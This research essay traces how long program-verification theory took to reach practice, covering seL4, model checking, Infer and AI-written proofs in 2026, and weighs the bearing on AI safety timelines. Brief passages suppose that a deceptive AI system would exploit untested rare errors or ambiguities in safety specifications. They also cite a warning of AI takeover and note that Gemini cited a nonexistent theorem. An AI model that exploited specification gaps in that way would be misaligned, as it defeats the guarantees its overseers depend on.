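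Even the successful ideas took very different lengths of time to reach practice. In the 1970s, Tony Hoare helped develop two ways for parts of a program to run at the same time without interfering. He published one in 1978, and Ada's designers used it in their language, whose manual included it by 1980. He and Per Brinch Hansen worked out the other in the early 1970s. It appeared in a research language within a few years but reached a mass audience only with Java in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years after it was developed.

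This variation makes it risky to apply an average of 17 years to machine learning, where some theories may reach practice faster. Programmers have to learn a new language and keep billions of lines of old code running. A company that trains a new model can adopt a new learning-rate rule in its next run, and muP had an outside user about five years after the first analyses. A theory that required companies to write specifications, or to change how they build and check models, would face obstacles more like Rust's. Much of the theory that safety researchers want is of this second kind, so capabilities could benefit from theory first even if both kinds were ready at the same time.

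## How long program verification took to reach practice

Program verification means proving that a particular program meets its specification, which is harder than ruling out a few kinds of mistake in every program, as Rust's compiler does. Researchers had a method that worked for small programs by 1969. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) described verification as still "a bit of a fringe pursuit" in December 2025, but expects AI-written proofs to change that. Some of the theory did reach practice after about 14 to 40 years, but companies mostly adopted weaker versions than its inventors had hoped for.

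### Proving a three-line program

The method that Tony Hoare published in 1969 uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}, known as Hoare triples. Such a statement means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Take a program that swaps the values of x and y:

```
t = x
x = y
y = t
```

Each line copies the value on the right into the variable on the left. If a and b are the starting values, the precondition is "x is a and y is b", and the postcondition is "x is b and y is a". The proof works backwards, using one rule. For a condition to hold for a variable after a line copies a value into it, the condition must hold for that value before the line runs.

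1. At the end, x must be b and y must be a. The third line copies t into y, so before it x must be b and t must be a.
2. The second line copies y into x, so before it y must be b and t must be a.
3. The first line copies x into t, so before it y must be b and x must be a. This is the precondition, so the program is correct for all values of a and b.

If a programmer forgets t and writes only x = y and then y = x, working backwards shows that y would have to equal both a and b at the start. The proof succeeds only if a and b are equal, which is exactly when the faulty program gives the right result.

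Loops are harder because the proof has to cover any number of repetitions. It needs an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items added so far. In a large program someone has to find many invariants, and no method finds them all automatically.

Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware correct. They could then predict the program's behavior with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics" (quoted in Vardi, *Program Verification*).

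### Five theories and their first uses

Other theories of verification followed. Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges instead of exact values. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 1 is between 1 and 11, so a program that uses x + 1 as an index into a list of twelve items can't read past the end. Temporal logic describes behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Model checking tests such statements automatically by exploring every state the system can reach. Separation logic extends Hoare's method to programs that store and pass around memory addresses.

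| Theory | Published | First major use | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic | 1969 | Proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel | 2009 | 40 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | Astrée, on Airbus flight-control software | 2003 | 26 |
| Temporal logic for programs | 1977 | TLA+, at Amazon | 2011 | 34 |
| Model checking | 1981 | Chip design | Mid-1990s | About 14 |
| Separation logic | 2001 | Infer, on Facebook's phone apps | By 2015 | About 14 |

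The events in the fourth column represent different degrees of adoption. Several chip companies were using model checkers by the mid-1990s, which is close to routine use. Infer and TLA+ each became routine at one company first. The seL4 proof was a research project, so 40 years is the time to a first convincing demonstration, and the lag to routine use of full proofs is longer.

The starting dates are also debatable. Leslie Lamport published the particular temporal logic behind TLA+ in 1994, only 17 years before Amazon's engineers started using it. Separation logic builds on Hoare logic, which dates from 1969, and counting from then would make Infer's lag 46 years.

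### Chips, which nobody can patch

Model checking was hard to apply to large circuits because a circuit with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states. Thirty bits allow about a billion states, and 100 bits allow about 10³⁰. Around 1990, researchers learned to represent huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them, which let them check some circuits with 10²⁰ states. Faster machines and better solvers (programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula) then let them check circuits with even more states.

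Then a costly failure gave managers a reason to adopt verification. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. A table it used for division was missing entries, so it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one random division in nine billion would go wrong. Software could work around the flaw, but Intel could not correct the chips it had already sold. It eventually offered to replace them and took a charge of $475 million.

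After the Pentium bug, Intel greatly expanded formal verification. Arithmetic circuits were too hard for ordinary model checkers, so its engineers combined related methods with theorem proving. For the Core i7 processor, released in 2008, they made formal verification the main method of checking the part that carries out calculations, and dropped much of the usual testing of that part. Companies were already adopting model checkers before the Pentium bug, but the bug showed how much an error could cost.

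Vardi gives two reasons for the success of model checking in the chip industry. Correcting a chip after production is very difficult, and model checking costs less than full verification because it is more automatic and covers only selected properties. The first reason partly supports the one-chance argument for theory in AI safety, because companies paid for proofs where they could not easily repair mistakes. However, they also had a precise and undisputed description of what the circuit should do, such as return the correct answer to a division.

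### A proved kernel

A kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, including its libraries, has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

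The proof had two stages. The first showed that a detailed design matched an abstract specification, and the second showed that the C code matched the design. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants. By the time the second stage began, people using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

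In the 1970s a team at UCLA had attempted something similar. In five person-years they finished 90% of their specification and 20% of their proofs, and the simplifications they made to ease the proof slowed the kernel down tenfold. By 2009 theorem-proving software was far better. Klein and colleagues also designed seL4 to be provable, for example by restricting it to one processor and minimizing interruptions. Even so, seL4 passed a message between programs in 224 clock cycles, compared with 206 for a rival with hand-tuned code, although the proof did not yet cover the fast version of the message-passing code.

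A narrower goal mattered as well. seL4 leaves most of an operating system's work to other programs. The Linux kernel already had more than ten million lines of code, over a thousand times as many as seL4.

The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. The team has since extended it to the binary code that the processor runs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. The hardware remains a weak point. Vardi cites the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets by exploiting processor features that the logical description of the processor omits.

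### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Long before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, restated it in their own words and used it elsewhere, not because a chain of formal logic supports it. Even this process can miss mistakes, as it did for eleven years with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. A program's verification gets no such scrutiny, they said, because it runs to dozens of tedious pages even for a small program and nobody wants to read it.

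Some of their other objections do not depend on readers:

- Real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates.
- Programs change constantly, and proving the new version may be as hard as proving the old one.
- A large system is more than a collection of small, provable algorithms. By one estimate, over half the code handles error messages and the user interface.
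- A requirement starts out as an informal wish, so the step from the wish to a formal specification cannot itself be formal.

They also feared that a proof would make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected none.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that program proofs would not earn trust because nobody would read them. That argument is weaker now. The paper dismissed as unworkable a machine that would find proofs by itself, but in the seL4 project people wrote the proof and a machine checked it. Nobody has to read 200,000 lines of proof if a small, well-studied program has checked every step. Vardi concedes that proofs need a social process, but points out that with such tools people need to agree only on the checker's small logical core.

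Lamport replied to the three critics in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later note on the letter, he wrote that they had made some excellent observations but had offered a false choice between ignoring verification and a wholly unrealistic version of it. Most later successes lie between those two.

In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton looks back with mixed feelings on the critique of program verification he wrote with two colleagues, but stands by its question "Who proves that the specification is correct?" One reader replied by citing an experiment on compilers. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in all of them. In CompCert, whose central part has a machine-checked proof, they found no error in the proved part after six years of processor time. That part's specification may still be imperfect,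 but the proof clearly made the compiler more reliable.

The objections that programs change and that specifications may be wrong have held up better. In the seL4 kernel, a small new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But a feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about than the code, and a third of its size when both are written in the same notation.

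### Finding bugs instead of proving correctness

Separation logic made it possible to prove things about small parts of a program and combine the results. Suppose x and y are memory addresses and a program stores 5 at x. If x and y happen to be the same address, the value at y changes too, so a proof in Hoare's original logic must keep considering which addresses might coincide. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, describes the remedy. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and Q of the other. The most important rule is that, with minor conditions on variables,

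if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

If a piece of code works correctly with its own part of memory, it leaves the rest unchanged. A proof about that code is then valid in any larger program that supplies that memory. The 2018 proof about Rust relies on the same logic.

People still had to write the preconditions, which was impractical for millions of lines of code. O'Hearn and three colleagues found a way for the tool to infer them by working out what must be true of memory for a piece of code to run safely. Three of them founded a company in 2009, and Facebook bought it in 2013. Their tool, Infer, was soon checking every change to Facebook's phone apps.

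Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that Infer had a much narrower goal than full verification. It looked for errors that no programmer wants, such as following an address that points to nothing or failing to release memory. Programmers did not have to write a specification, because the absence of these errors served as an implicit one. The team began with phone apps partly because Facebook could repair its website within hours but could not make people install a corrected app, which is a milder form of the chip designers' problem.

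The last obstacle was getting developers to fix the errors Infer found, a problem unrelated to logic. At first Infer ran overnight and the team sent developers a list of errors, almost none of which they fixed. When the same analysis commented on new code during code review, they fixed over 70%. By 2019 they had fixed more than 100,000 of the errors Infer reported, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). When Facebook's engineers urgently needed help with programs that do several things at once, the team gave up its plan to prove the absence of one type of error and built a tool that found many such errors quickly.

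The theory was still essential to Infer. A case study for REF 2021, the UK's assessment of university research, describes the tool's core as a faithful version of the original research.

Astrée and TLA+ also succeeded without trying to prove programs fully correct. In 2003 Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 were free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. The proof covered only run-time errors, and the method suited flight software because such programs do not request new memory as they run. At Amazon, engineers use TLA+ to describe a system's design, and a model checker searches it for mistakes. In one database it found a sequence of 35 steps that could have lost customers' data. Checking the design does not prove that the finished code follows it.

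### How software became reliable without proof

By the 1990s Hoare had partly given up his original vision. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he tries to explain why the disaster that had motivated his research never came.

In the mid-1970s, it was reasonable to expect that errors would limit the size of programs. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines, and any error could in principle be catastrophic. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines and received thousands of updates a year. Hoare cites an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, which traced only ten or so to software errors, mostly errors that gave cancer patients the wrong radiation dose. Programmers had proved hardly any of this software correct.

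Hoare gives most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Managers made experienced colleagues review every stage of a project, from requirements to test results, and would not let the project continue until the reviewers were satisfied. Good teams treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in their working methods, and looked for that fault as well as correcting the code.

Many teams did just correct the code, and Hoare wondered why this worked so well. He compares bugs to two kinds of mosquito. People swat the kind that bites at once and live with the kind that hardly ever bites. Suppose users report a hundred new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for 5,000 years. The program must then contain about half a million such errors, and correcting a hundred a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them. It is cheaper to leave these errors alone, and users rarely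 meet them because they use a program in much the same way every day.

Programmers also built in safety margins, as bridge engineers do. They avoided clever tricks, checked for conditions that should never arise, and wrote programs to find and reset damaged records. Such checks increased one system's average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare notes that losing an occasional record is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in air traffic control.

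Formal methods had only a small direct role, but Hoare argues that they supplied the concepts. Programmers once used jumps that could send a program from any line to any other. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that jumps are never necessary, and Hoare says this theorem convinced senior IBM managers that they could safely ban jumps. Hoare logic helped explain why programs without jumps were better, since their proofs are simpler. Hoare also credits theory with strict type checking and with hiding a module's internal details from the rest of the program.

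Most of this research was more than twenty years old by 1996. Hoare saw the gap as healthy, because a company that adopts unfinished research will fail if the research fails. He suggested that theorists aim perhaps twenty years ahead of practice. His figure is close to Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years, but it is his impression from talking to programmers and managers, not a count of cases.

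Hoare had helped to create the theory, so his account of its influence also needs some caution. Zepcevski (2012), in *Complexity & Verification*, warns that insiders tend to describe the history of programming as steady progress towards better understanding. She argues that methods changed in response to particular problems, such as the growing size of programs and the difficulty of checking them. The IBM story is specific enough to be convincing, but nobody has measured how much the concepts contributed compared with reviews and tests.

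More seriously, the explanation for debugging's success depends on people using software in familiar ways, whereas attackers look for rare errors. In 2001 the Code Red worm used a single memory error in Microsoft's web server to infect more than 350,000 computers in under 14 hours. A deceptive AI system would likewise exploit whatever its developers had not tested, where the methods Hoare praises are weakest.

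He did expect formal methods to help with one type of rare error, in which several processes interfere with each other at an unlucky moment. He thought finding such an error before it occurred would be a major milestone. Amazon's engineers did this with TLA+ some fifteen years later.

### Theories missing from the table

All five theories in the table reached practice, which is why people still tell their stories. The UCLA kernel did not, and neither did the Provably Secure Operating System, another 1970s project, whose developers never completed any substantial proofs about its code. *New preprint* (Meyer, 2025) surveys verified systems in industry, but it too covers only systems that companies deployed and whose developers supplied information.

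The table therefore understates the typical lag, as Redwine and Riddle's average does. The median of the table's five lags is 26 years. If there were also five theories that had still not reached practice after more than 40 years, the median for all ten would be more than 40 years.

The same bias could make lags appear to shrink over time when they have not. A theory from 2001 can appear in a table made in 2026 only if it reached practice within 25 years. One that needs 40 years will not appear until 2041. The newest theory in the table has one of the shortest lags, but this does not show that theory now reaches practice faster. To find out whether lags are shrinking, researchers would have to list theories by the year they appeared, before knowing which succeeded, and follow all of them.

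### Neural networks have no written specification

A neural network is a program, so in principle people can write Hoare triples about it. George and colleagues' results on handwritten digits fit this form. The precondition limits how far an image may differ from a given one, and the postcondition is that the network's answer stays the same. But nobody can write the postcondition "the answer is honest" as a formula.

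De Millo and colleagues had noticed programs like this in 1979. One program worked out how to synthesize chemicals. It succeeded if it found a synthesis, and they could not see how anyone would begin to formalize that standard. They also mentioned numerical algorithms that worked "for no reason that anyone knows". Like companies that now use language models, engineers used these algorithms to build aeroplanes even though nobody could say exactly which inputs they were suitable for.

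The historical lags apply best to the ordinary software around a neural network. A verified kernel could help confine an AI agent to the files it is allowed to use. The theory and tools for this already exist, and whether people use them depends mainly on cost.

Infer suggests another route, which is to look for behavior that is a fault whatever the system is for. Researchers have a few candidates for neural networks, such as changing an answer because of an invisible change to an image. These faults are much further from what people worry about in networks than crashes are from what app developers worry about. Eliminating crashes is enough to make an app more valuable to its users, but a language model that resists tiny changes to its input can still lie.

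The table gives no estimate for trustworthy behaviour as a whole. The 40 years between Hoare logic and seL4 began after Hoare had explained what it means for a program to be correct. No one has yet explained what it means for a network to be honest or well-intentioned, and the time needed to do so will add to the lag.

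## Whether AI-written mathematics shortens the delay

The historical lags in verification date from when people had to write the proofs. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on 200,000 lines of proof about one small kernel. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long in the proof checker Lean. AI systems may write longer proofs than people would, but at the seL4 team's pace this one would have taken about 1,700 person-years.

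If proofs have become this easy to produce, theory might reach practice much sooner than it used to. How much sooner depends on how much of the old delay people spent proving things.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. One such problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

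A Lean check confirms the proof, but some of the other results have not been checked in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

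On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of operations needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a power of the table's width n, and the conjecture states that no power of n is enough for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ, so the number actually needed could still be almost anywhere between the two.

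AI systems have also answered old questions in learning theory, mostly about worst-case guarantees. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth asked whether a learner can always replace its training data with a few well-chosen examples. For example, suppose the positive points on a map all lie inside some rectangle and the negative points all lie outside it. However many points there are, the learner can keep just the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive ones, because the smallest rectangle around those four labels every point in the data correctly.

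For other kinds of rule, the number of examples to keep depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In a 2016 proof, this number grows exponentially with d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to about d² log² d. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints for about $344. The system's first proof needed about d¹⁶ examples, and it improved on this four times. People then simplified the proof.

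The theorem has almost no bearing on large neural networks, because their VC dimension d is usually at least about as large as the number of weights. For a billion weights, d² log² d is about 9 × 10²⁰, far more examples than any training set contains.

In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) worked with AI models to settle how quickly a learner can approach the accuracy of the best available rule when no rule is perfect. Their bound has the best possible form but includes a constant of 700 million. If the best rule errs 10% of the time and the confidence is 99%, the bound guarantees nothing until the learner has about 340 quadrillion examples, even for the simplest rules (d = 1).

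A third result concerns a method for solving systems of linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. It corrects its answer to fit one equation at a time, which makes it an early relative of the algorithms that train neural networks. Theorists had been able to guarantee a good worst-case speed only if the method returned the average of all its successive answers. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, used two AI models to prove essentially the same guarantee for the last answer alone. Engineers hardly ever used the average, so the theorem justified what they were already doing.

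### Which stages get shorter

To get from theory to practice, someone has to find a concept, state it precisely, prove that it works, build a tool and persuade people to use it. AI has clearly made the proving step faster.

In Mathiasen and colleagues' project, finding the right statement took months, even with AI help, while proving it took far less time. They began in spring 2026, and their main obstacle was that they did not know whether a certain kind of lemma could be true. From May to early August they used AI models to study simple cases, which led them to a general argument. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lemma, with hints for the rest of the proof but none for the lemma. In 11 of 16 runs, the model produced an essentially correct outline of the lemma's proof and completed the remaining steps. The runs took about two hours on average.

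A good proof can still give a weak result if the statement it proves was badly chosen. In an earlier project on Kaczmarz's method, Dereziński and Dong had reduced their question to an inequality, and ChatGPT proved a version of it. This guaranteed an error of ε after about 1/ε^(4/3) steps, instead of the 1/ε they wanted. For an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, this means 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. ChatGPT's result was nearly the best the inequality could give, so the weakness was in the reduction, which people had worked out.

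They next asked two models to answer the whole question. ChatGPT declined after 93 minutes, and Gemini gave an incomplete argument and cited a theorem that did not exist. But Gemini had also noticed a connection with a distant branch of mathematics. Dereziński and Dong recognized its value and stated it as a precise conjecture, which ChatGPT proved.

In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on nine questions taken from open problems at a 2026 learning theory conference. In two of the nine runs, it produced a theorem that answered the original question. The others led to special cases or needed extra assumptions. The team explains that a question in this field often leaves open which models, data and measure of success would make a theorem both true and informative. Specialists had already written up these nine questions for other specialists, and a question such as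 whether a model is honest is much further from being a theorem.

Making proofs easier to produce does little for building tools if the theorems do not lead to practical methods. One of OpenAI's October results is a way of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps, compared with about n³ for the schoolbook method. Neural networks spend most of their computation on such multiplications. By these formulas, the new method would take a thousandth as many steps for n = 10,000. But the formulas leave out constant factors, and engineers do not use the previous record-holding methods, which take about n^2.37 steps, because those factors are enormous. A practical version of the new method would make training cheaper and so speed up capabilities.

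Easier proofs would have made little difference to Rust, whose developers released it almost three years before anyone proved its rules sound, but a large difference to seL4, where the proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Easier proofs also weaken one of De Millo and colleagues' best objections to verification, that programs change constantly and each change may require a new proof. If an AI system can redo in a day what took the seL4 team a person-year, frequent changes are no longer a reason to avoid verification.

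### Whether proof will run ahead of AI research

Some safety researchers argued in 2026 that making proofs easy to produce would help safety more than capabilities, because developers can improve capabilities by trial and error. They expected AI systems to be better than almost anyone at solving well-stated mathematical problems by early 2027. They cited forecasts with median dates of June 2028 for AI that automates coding and December 2028 for an AI researcher better than any person. If these dates are right, then for 15 to 21 months people's ability to verify and understand models will improve faster than the models themselves.

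To use that time, the researchers wanted investment in software that turns safety questions into formal specifications. They estimated that the few organizations doing related work had raised a total of $105–145 million, more than half of it from one British programme.

The main objection is that there are hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would make advanced AI much safer. Physicists and economists are not waiting for many theorems either, because most of the work on a scientific question goes into formulating it mathematically. Critics add that an AI system could be superhuman at proving theorems but poor at inventing concepts. This weakness would be hard to notice, because the system would still solve nearly every problem people knew how to state.

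Defenders reply that proofs that take little effort also help people invent concepts. A researcher who proposes a definition can find out within hours what follows from it, and drop it if the consequences are absurd. They also point out that some questions are closer to mathematics than others. The correctness of software is close, splitting a network into understandable circuits is less so, and the properties of minds are far away.

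An OpenAI model refuted the Alignment Research Center's conjecture, and this result supports both sides. If the center's researchers had been able to ask such a model at the start, they would have saved most of the person-year they spent on the conjecture. But they still need a better definition of "mechanistic", which the counterexample did not provide.

It is also uncertain whether verification will get ahead. Nora Ammann, who directs the British programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that people's ability to check the software has not kept up. Proofs could eventually close this gap, but at present the same AI systems are widening it.

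If the hard part is choosing what to work on, it matters whether AI can help choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by five percentage points, so the decline may not be real. Still, there is no sign that the rapid progress in mathematics has improved models' judgement about safety research. Judging proposals is a different skill from inventing them, and Gemini's contribution to the Kaczmarz proof shows that a model can produce a valuable idea without being able to defend it.

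### A programme that practice overtook

The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has already had to rethink its plans because of fast progress in AI. ARIA, the government's research agency, backs it with £59 million, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and will end in late 2027.

The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. Successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The plan was for one group of teams to develop the mathematical tools, another to train specialized AI systems to use them, and a third to apply the results to real systems.

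In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plans for training specialized systems, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the skills the programme had intended to pay for, and that the programme would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million set aside for the training went to the mathematical tools instead.

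The plans for applications changed too. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA now considers that progress has refuted the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple in 2026, says the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by verifying the software and hardware it depends on.

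Its theorists are developing a common mathematical language for systems that combine very different parts, such as a power grid with digital controls, unpredictable weather and a neural network. Other teams are building a database for AI agents that accepts a theorem only if a valid proof comes with it. The programme also funds work on how people can check specifications and how to settle whose preferences they should reflect. In cybersecurity, it invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

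Dalrymple's leading example is a verified firewall for the connections that control power and water systems. It has a good precedent in an American military programme that tested seL4 and other verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The software withstood sustained attacks.

Fast progress made the specialized training unnecessary but the tools more valuable, because better models can do more with them. It also weakened the political plan, which mathematics could not have saved. The programme kept its mathematics by narrowing its goal. A verified firewall can protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack even if nobody understands the AI, but it does not make the AI more trustworthy. Most of this mathematics is also for describing and verifying systems, so the case is weak evidence about the value of a theory of learning.

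The tools may also speed up capabilities. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train their models, because a proof must cover every case, so it is harder to fake than a program that passes a list of tests. Models trained this way would get better at formal reasoning in general. ARIA sees this as a benefit to both sides, since better models would also make the tools more useful.

### If AI understands itself first

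One could also conclude from the 2026 proofs that people should stop working on a theory of learning, because AI systems will produce one first. Some uses of theory would still be possible if AI systems wrote it. The Alignment Research Center already expects the explanations in its estimates to be too large for anyone to read. If a checker confirms that a proof is valid, people can rely on the theorem without understanding the proof.

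People still have to understand what the theorem states. When Dereziński and Dong asked whether an error bound held for some constant, they left it slightly unclear whether the constant could depend on the number of unknowns. In some conversations Gemini let the constant depend on that number, which made the problem much easier. Most experts would have known what was meant. A similar ambiguity in a safety specification could lead to a valid proof of a worthless guarantee, and a deceptive model would have a reason to look for such ambiguities. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

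Simon and colleagues' point about regulation is a reason for people to understand the theory too, since a description that only AI systems understand would not help a legislator. Learning mechanics also has a safeguard that pure theorems lack, because experiments can test its laws. If an AI system proposed a law for how training data affect honesty, researchers who did not trust the system could still test the law by training some small models.

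People may be able to learn from AI-written theory fairly quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games proof shows that learning from AI-written mathematics can also be much harder. A theory of learning that people could use would have to be readable as well as correct, and a proof checker tests only correctness.

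### The time left

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The historical lags imply a deadline for clearly stating any idea that is to be in use by November 2029.

| Precedent | Lag in years | Latest date for the idea |
|---|---|---|
| muP, to its first outside user | About 5 | 2024 |
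| Redwine and Riddle's software technologies, average | 17 | 2012 |
| Rust's ideas, to Android | About 20 | About 2009 |
| Five theories of program verification, median | 26 | 2003 |

Large language models hardly existed before 2018, so only muP's lag is short enough for ideas about them to have come into use. AI could shorten the other lags, but perhaps not enough. In Redwine and Riddle's cases, a working technology took about 7.5 years to reach popular use. Even if AI had eliminated all the earlier stages, that wait would be more than twice Christiano's three years.

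That comparison may be too pessimistic, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Only those companies would need to adopt a safety method, whereas a programming language needs millions of programmers to adopt it. But a company will hesitate to adopt a method that makes its product worse, as differential privacy did with VaultGemma, and making the proof easier to produce would not change that.

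Christiano was also warning of a high risk, which leaves a substantial chance of more time. With fifteen years instead of three, a theory stated clearly today could reach practice even at close to the old average speed. For the next three years, the best prospects are existing ideas held back mainly by the work of proving them. Verified software that limits what an AI agent can do is one of them, since its theory is decades old and most of the work on seL4 went into the proof.

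## How earlier studies measured what basic research contributes

The histories of Rust and seL4 show how particular ideas reached practice, but not how much of a whole technology's progress depends on theory. In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to measure something close to this by counting the research results behind weapons and civilian inventions. The Defense Department found that research done simply to understand the world had contributed almost nothing to the weapons, while the National Science Foundation found that such research accounted for most of the results behind the civilian inventions. Basic research is a broader category than mathematical foundations, because it includes experiments, but measuring the effect of theory raises the same problems.

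### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and it wanted to know what it had got for the money. Teams of scientists and engineers investigated 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes the teams' methods.

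Each team compared a system with its predecessor and listed the new ideas that had made it better. The team asked the engineers who used each idea where they had got it, then asked that source the same question, and continued until it reached the originators. The teams counted events, each made up of a new idea and the work of testing whether it was feasible. Each team had about three months per system.

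The teams documented 710 events, 91% in technology and 9% (about 64) in science. In 98% of the science events, the scientists had a practical problem in mind. Less than 0.5% of all 710 events, or at most three, came from people whose main aim was to extend knowledge.

Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, also pointed out in *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967) that most of the improvement in a weapon came from many innovations working together. Only 10% of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the weapon's predecessor. A better howitzer took five to seven innovations, including a stronger steel and a way of welding aluminium. The second version of the Minuteman missile took about 50.

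The Defense Department also compared events with spending. Industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion on research over the same period, nearly 40% of the total, but had independently paid for only about 5% of the events. The Department took this as evidence that it could not rely on others to do its research. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people the Department pays to work on missiles are more likely to invent things that missiles need.

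### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research at American universities, commissioned a study in response. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago completed the study, called TRACES ("Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science"), in 1968. It covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory), and matrix isolation, a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

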